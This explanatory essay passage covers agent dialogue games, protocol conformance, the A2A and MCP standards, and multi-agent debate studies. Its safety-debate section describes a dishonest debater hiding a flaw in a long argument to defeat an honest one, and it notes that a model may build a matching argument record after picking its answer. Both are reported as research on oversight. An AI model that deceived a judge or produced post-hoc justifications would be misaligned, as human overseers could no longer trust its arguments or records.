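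Their test case was the handling of motor insurance claims at AGFIL, an Irish insurer, with six agents including a policyholder, a call centre and a repairer. They checked, for instance, whether the call centre could commit to assigning a garage, whether it could fulfil that commitment, and whether it could ever fail to do so. The original model contained no violations. When they imagined a policyholder that didn't pay for the insurance, the checker produced a sequence of events showing the broken commitment.

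The complexity of checking a protocol depends on how the designer describes the system. The problem is P-complete, and so solvable in polynomial time, if the description lists every combined state of the agents, but PSPACE-complete if it describes each agent separately. Ten agents with ten states each can be described separately with 100 states, but together they may have ten billion combinations. A method that takes polynomial time in the number of combinations can therefore take exponential time in the size of the description.

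Bentahar and colleagues tested systems of up to 48 agents:

| Agents | Reachable states | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41 | 1 second | 11 MB |
| 24 | 2.7 million | 49 seconds | 47 MB |
| 36 | 4.3 billion | 7.6 minutes | 44 MB |
| 48 | 6.9 trillion | 4 hours | 132 MB |

The checker could handle trillions of states because it stored large sets of them as compact Boolean functions instead of listing them individually. In *On the Verification of Social Commitments and Time*, El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2011) point out that this technique reduces state explosion but doesn't eliminate it.

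Tests of one scenario can't confirm a worst-case bound, although Bentahar and colleagues say the modest growth in memory confirms their PSPACE result. The scenario may also be easy to enlarge. Every six extra agents multiplied the number of states by about 40, close to what separate copies of the original 41-state system would produce. Forty-eight agents that all had commitments to each other could be much harder to check.

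Later studies extended the method. *Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* adds trust between agents and reports the same two complexity results. *Reducing model checking commitments for agent communication to model checking ARCTL*, by El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues, translates a commitment logic into logics for which checking methods already exist, and the problem is again PSPACE-complete. El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues (2018) cover commitments with real-time requirements, which matter, for example, when a shop's loading bay is free only until ten.

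### Does the agent follow the protocol?

A proof about a protocol applies only to agents that obey it. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2003), in *Protocol Conformance for Logic-based Agents*, define three levels of obedience:

- **Weak conformance:** the agent never sends an illegal message.
- **Exhaustive conformance:** it also sends at least one legal reply to every legal message it receives.
- **Robust conformance:** it also answers illegal messages, for example with "not understood".

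An agent that never says anything is weakly conformant. That is acceptable in a Dutch auction, where silence means no and the price falls until somebody accepts. In a game such as DC, where silence counts as consent, a silent agent could commit itself to something it rejects.

Endriss and colleagues give a quick test for weak conformance. It works for agents whose strategies are lists of if-then rules, and for protocols in which the latest message alone determines the permitted replies. Suppose the protocol lets an agent answer a proposal by accepting, rejecting or making a new proposal. The carrier's agent has one rule to accept if a van is free and another to reject if the customer owes money. The test ignores these private conditions and checks only the replies. Both are permitted, so these rules can't produce an illegal answer, whatever the agent knows.

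The test can reject an agent that would behave correctly. The carrier's agent would fail if it also had a rule to challenge proposals from enemies, even if it had no enemies. The test also can't establish exhaustive conformance. When no van is free and the customer owes nothing, neither of the carrier's rules applies and the agent stays silent. To find such gaps, the designer has to examine what the agent knows as well as its rules.

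An agent that always gives a legal reply may still be useless. For example, an agent that rejects every proposal follows the four-message protocol but never makes a deal. *Competent Agents and Customising Protocols* therefore treats competence, the ability to reach a particular state of the interaction, as a separate property.

Checking an agent in advance requires access to its rules, which a rival company is unlikely to provide. The agent's owner can install a filter that blocks illegal messages, but other agents can't verify that the filter is there, so they have to monitor the dialogue as it happens. The message log is enough to detect an illegal move, because the protocol is public and the log shows what state the dialogue had reached.

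The log can't show whether an agent believed what it said, which was Singh's complaint about the older message languages. It can show commitments, because the messages create them. If the carrier's agent accepts a slot from half past nine to ten, the log records the debtor, the creditor and the action. In *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, Venkatraman and Singh developed a test of whether an agent's behaviour complies with a commitment protocol. According to El Menshawy and colleagues, the test concentrates on when an agent can check the commitments others made to it.

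The monitor also needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a record from the loading bay that no van arrived. The commitment should have a deadline too. If the carrier's agent promises only that a van will come, then no matter how long the shop waits, it can't prove that the promise was broken.

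## Do dialogue games work for agents built on language models?

Most of the agents described so far reasoned from logical formulas, lists of roles or ready-made arguments supplied by a designer. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, doesn't need these. If its owner writes in plain English that the loading bay is free only until ten, the agent can ask the carrier for an earlier slot, give the reason and understand the carrier's objection.

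Language models don't get around the hardness results, because they aren't solving the same problem. A model can write something that reads like an argument within seconds, while searching a large knowledge base for one could take years. But the model's premises may be inconsistent or may not entail the conclusion, and it may fail to find an argument that exists.

The replies may also contradict each other. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an agent might say that the bay is free until ten and later say noon. Writing the protocol into the model's instructions makes illegal replies less likely but not impossible. The conformance test for agents with if-then rules can't be applied to a language model, because it has no list of such rules to inspect.

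A designer who wants a guarantee has to put ordinary software around the model. After each incoming message, the software could take these steps:

1. Look up the permitted replies.
2. Have the model choose one of them and write the content.
3. Reject the reply if its label is illegal, and ask again.
4. Update the commitment stores and send the message.

Software can easily check a reply's label, but the text may not match it. A reply labelled "accept" might read "Agreed, as long as the van comes at noon", which is a new proposal. The stores cause a similar problem, because the software has to recognise that "we can unload at noon" contradicts "the bay is free only until ten". Castagna and colleagues describe *argument mining*, in which a program finds the arguments in a text and then predicts how they relate. A mistake at either stage would put a false entry in the record.

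Experiments with formal rules, such as *ArgRE* and the political debates, have given mixed results. In *States as Strings as Strategies*, Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues (2024) restricted the agents' strategies instead. They modelled dialogue as a game with payoffs, in which an agent chooses from a short list of instructions to the model, such as to sound assertive or submissive, and the model then writes the sentence. They preferred a finite list partly because some of the corresponding problems are NP-hard when the choices are continuous, as they are for a model's internal settings. A program can search the list for a good strategy, but the model may still write something that a negotiation protocol would forbid.

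### What the current standards define

Companies already connect their agents through two open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and databases. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A that August, and A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation a year later, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A, but Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only five of 22 AI firms use it.

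The shop's agent could book a van through A2A as follows:

1. **Discovery:** it downloads the carrier's *agent card*, a file at a fixed web address that lists what the carrier's agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
2. **Message:** it asks whether a van can come between nine and ten on Thursday.
3. **Task:** the carrier's agent opens a task, marks it "input required" and asks whether half past nine would do.
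4. **Result:** the shop's agent agrees. The carrier's agent sends a booking confirmation and marks the task "completed".

A task can be in one of nine states, including an "unspecified" placeholder. Four of them end the task: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Ghumare notes that illegal moves, such as sending a message to a finished task or trying to cancel it, produce named errors.

These rules cover the progress of the work but not the argument. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the required fields of a message are an identifier, the sender's role (client or agent) and the content, which can be text, a file or structured data. No field specifies whether the message is a proposal, a promise or a challenge. "Half past nine should be fine" could be a binding acceptance or a guess, and a program that reads only the standard fields can't distinguish between them.

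Taking on a task doesn't create a social commitment either. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines a "rejected" task as one that the agent has decided not to perform. The agent may decide this after it has started, and the definition doesn't require it to give a reason.

MCP is even less like a conversation. Under the July 2026 version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), each request must contain everything needed to process it, and a server must not rely on earlier requests for context. If a server needs more information, it returns "input required", and the client repeats the request with the answers attached. Any copy of a server can now handle any request, which makes large systems easier to run, according to the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026). But the connection can't keep a commitment store, so the application has to keep one and pass its identifier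 with every request.

| | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 | Typical dialogue game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Agent card | Optional request for a server's capabilities | Not covered |
| Message format | Sender's role and content | Request, response or notification | Locution and content |
| Record of progress | Task state and history | None in the core; an extension adds tasks | Moves so far and commitment stores |
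| Permitted replies | Limited by the state of the task | Result, error or request for input | Listed for each locution |
| Commitments | Not defined | Not defined | Defined for each locution |
| Reasons | Allowed in the content | Allowed in the content | Required after a challenge, in many games |

FIPA ACL defined its message types by agents' private beliefs. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* avoids that problem, since one of its principles is that agents can work together without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. But it doesn't replace those beliefs with public commitments.

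A designer could add a dialogue game to A2A as an extension, with the locution stored in each message's metadata. An A2A agent can list extensions on its card and mark one as required, in which case any client must understand and follow it.

### Debate compared with a vote

The best-studied form of argument among language models is *multi-agent debate*. Several models answer a question, then read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. A majority vote decides the final answer. The debate has no commitment stores or rules about challenges, so it is closer to free conversation than to the persuasion protocols.

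Early studies often compared a debate with a single answer from one model. This is an unfair test, because three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, also compared such debates with a majority vote over nine independent answers. They used 23 models and 100 questions for each of these tasks:

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
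|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on the last three tasks, but it never did significantly better than the vote, and it did worse on common-sense questions. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) and took 1.6 times as long.

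Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% without an exchange to 87.2% after one, and further rounds added nothing. Ferreira and colleagues also found that some transcripts had grown too long for the models to process in full, and the software had given no warning. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to about level with it.

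Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found a similar pattern in nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single answer, but in 53 of these it did not beat several sampled answers. On average, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points below baselines that used several samples or a matched budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may not be typical of the literature.

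Discussion can lower accuracy because agents abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose that in each round, an agent with a wrong answer has a 20% chance of correcting it, and an agent with a right answer has a 10% chance of giving it up. If half the agents start out right, the share rises to 55% after one round. If 80% start out right, it falls to 76%. With *g* as the first chance and *h* as the second, the share moves towards

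*g* / (*g* + *h*),

which is two thirds here. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model assumes that the two chances don't depend on how many other agents are right. In practice, the company matters: *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that adding a weak model to a debate with a strong one can make the result worse than if they had not talked. An outside check, such as running the tests on a piece of software, can help by blocking wrong revisions.

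The rules of the debate also affect the results. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares several protocols on six pairs of models, using F2, a score that combines precision and recall. Only one protocol, ColMAD, did better on average than the stronger model of each pair working alone. Another, CopMAD, lost between 14 and 45 points on four of the six pairs. It is therefore risky to generalize from one set of rules to all dialogue.

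### How the token bill grows

In a debate, every agent has to read what the others wrote. Let *K* be the number of agents, *T* the number of rounds, *c* the tokens in the question and *a* the tokens in an answer. If agents read only the other agents' answers from the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's accounting gives a total of

*KT*(*c* + *a*) + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*a*.

The first part covers reading the question and writing an answer, and the second covers reading the other agents' answers. The table applies this to three rounds, with 500 tokens for the question and for each answer. In the last column, agents reread all the answers from earlier rounds.

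| Agents | Calls to a model | Tokens, previous round only | Tokens, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 15,000 | 22,500 |
| 5 | 15 | 35,000 | 52,500 |
| 10 | 30 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| 30 | 90 | 960,000 | 1,440,000 |

Ten times as many agents make ten times as many calls but use 64 times as many tokens in both versions. Each extra round adds a fixed number of tokens if agents read only the latest answers, and an increasing number if they reread the full history. This growth is polynomial, so the exchange is tractable in that sense, but the formula doesn't measure whether the agents reach a correct answer.

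Adding agents can also reduce how much each one reasons. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) points out that each additional agent brings messages that the others must process. If every agent has a fixed number of tokens, processing these messages leaves fewer for reasoning.

### When agents know different things

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a group produces from *C*. Writing I for the amount of information that one thing gives about another,

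I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A perfect reasoner with all the evidence would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the messages.

Real models aren't perfect reasoners, and some may use the evidence better after discussing it. A more important limit for agent societies is that the argument applies only when one agent has all the evidence. A carrier won't give its drivers' records to every customer, so its agent has to talk with the customers' agents instead.

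Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this situation by dividing evidence about four candidates among five copies of Llama 3.1, a small model with eight billion parameters. The copies had to choose one candidate. Each copy saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. The test had 200 items.

| Set-up | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
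| Guessing at random | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages from unrelated items | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote by the five agents without talking | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 answers, with nearly the same tokens as the debate | 1.0% |

Debate beat voting here, because extra votes based on the same misleading evidence don't help, but it still did worse than guessing. The agents all mentioned every one of their private facts in only 6% of items. When an agent and its four partners had all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer 4.4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages came from unrelated items. The agents had settled on an answer before sharing the evidence against it.

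A dialogue game could target this failure, for example by forbidding any agent to name a candidate until every agent has asserted its private facts. This resembles the revised inquiry protocol by Parsons and colleagues, in which agents state every relevant rule at once. The experiment didn't test this restriction. Today's best models are much stronger than the one it tested, so they may share evidence without the restriction.

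### Debate before a judge with limited computing power

AI safety researchers also use "debate" for a contest in which two models argue before a judge who couldn't answer the question alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do.

The contract example, in which the shop and the carrier fix terms in turn, shows how such a judge can be useful. One debater claims that the shop can force the formula to come out true and plays the shop, while its opponent plays the carrier. Once they have fixed every term, the judge only has to check whether the finished contract makes the formula true. With perfect play, the first debater wins exactly when the claim is right. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE this way. With one adviser and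 no opponent, the same judge could decide only the problems in NP, by checking short proofs.

In an early experiment, the judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

In the PSPACE result, the judge's work is tractable but the debaters' is not, because finding the perfect move can be PSPACE-complete. A dishonest debater could also make the honest debater's work harder by presenting a thousand-step argument with one mistake hidden in it. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the mistake without far more computation than its opponent used. The judge could then mistake the honest debater's silence for a concession. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

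Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address part of the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They consider questions that a person could answer by following a step-by-step procedure, given enough time. One debater writes out the steps, the other points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially more.

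This guarantee requires a procedure of polynomial length whose individual steps the judge can check. If the procedure relies on human judgments, which can vary, its final answer must also not change much when the probability of any judgment shifts slightly. Many arguments about policy or safety don't come with such a procedure.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, changes the roles. A *prover* divides its claim into smaller claims, and an *estimator* gives each of them a probability. The prover must then say whether the estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues on a smaller claim. The estimator can succeed without finding the hidden mistake, as long as the prover can't show that its estimates are wrong. This is easier if the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either.

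Under this protocol, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. A thousand-step argument that fails if any one step is wrong isn't stable, so the proof doesn't cover true claims whose only known arguments are this fragile. The proofs also concern ideal strategies, which developers would still have to train models to find.

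### Fixed rules or free conversation?

The main advantage of free conversation is that nobody has to write the vocabulary in advance. An agent like Ben could explain why the journal paper matters, which was impossible with Karunatillake and colleagues' nine predicates. Free conversation can also be quick, as it was in the supply-chain negotiations between GPT-5.2 agents.

But a free conversation may go wrong in ways that a simple rule could prevent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulated a market in which language-model agents traded with each other. Buyers tended to take the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A protocol could forbid buyers to accept anything before a deadline, so that slower sellers had a chance to reply. The software could enforce this rule without understanding any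 of the arguments.

Fixed rules also make it easier to hold someone responsible, but a commitment store is of little use in a dispute if nobody can establish who made the commitments. In Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the data company Eon reports that A2A didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough about an answer's origins for a second person to check it. Eon's engineers would still choose A2A. MCP has a similar gap, since it doesn't verify the names that clients and servers supply for themselves.

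Castagna and colleagues argue that formal argumentation could make a chatbot's replies more transparent, because a program can show which arguments it accepted and why. This record explains a reply only if the reply depends on the program's evaluation of the arguments. If a model chooses its answer first and then constructs an argumentation framework to match, the record will be misleading even though it looks orderly.

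Agents can reach a checkable agreement by formalising only part of their conversation. They could discuss the loading bay in ordinary language and use fixed locutions only to make, accept, withdraw or cancel an offer. An acceptance would have separate fields for the debtor, creditor, action and deadline, and would be signed by the agent that sent it. The software could then ignore "half past nine should be fine" and record a social commitment only when the carrier's agent sends a formal acceptance. This would leave false reasons unchecked, but the shop could prove what the carrier had promised without using another language model to interpret the transcript.
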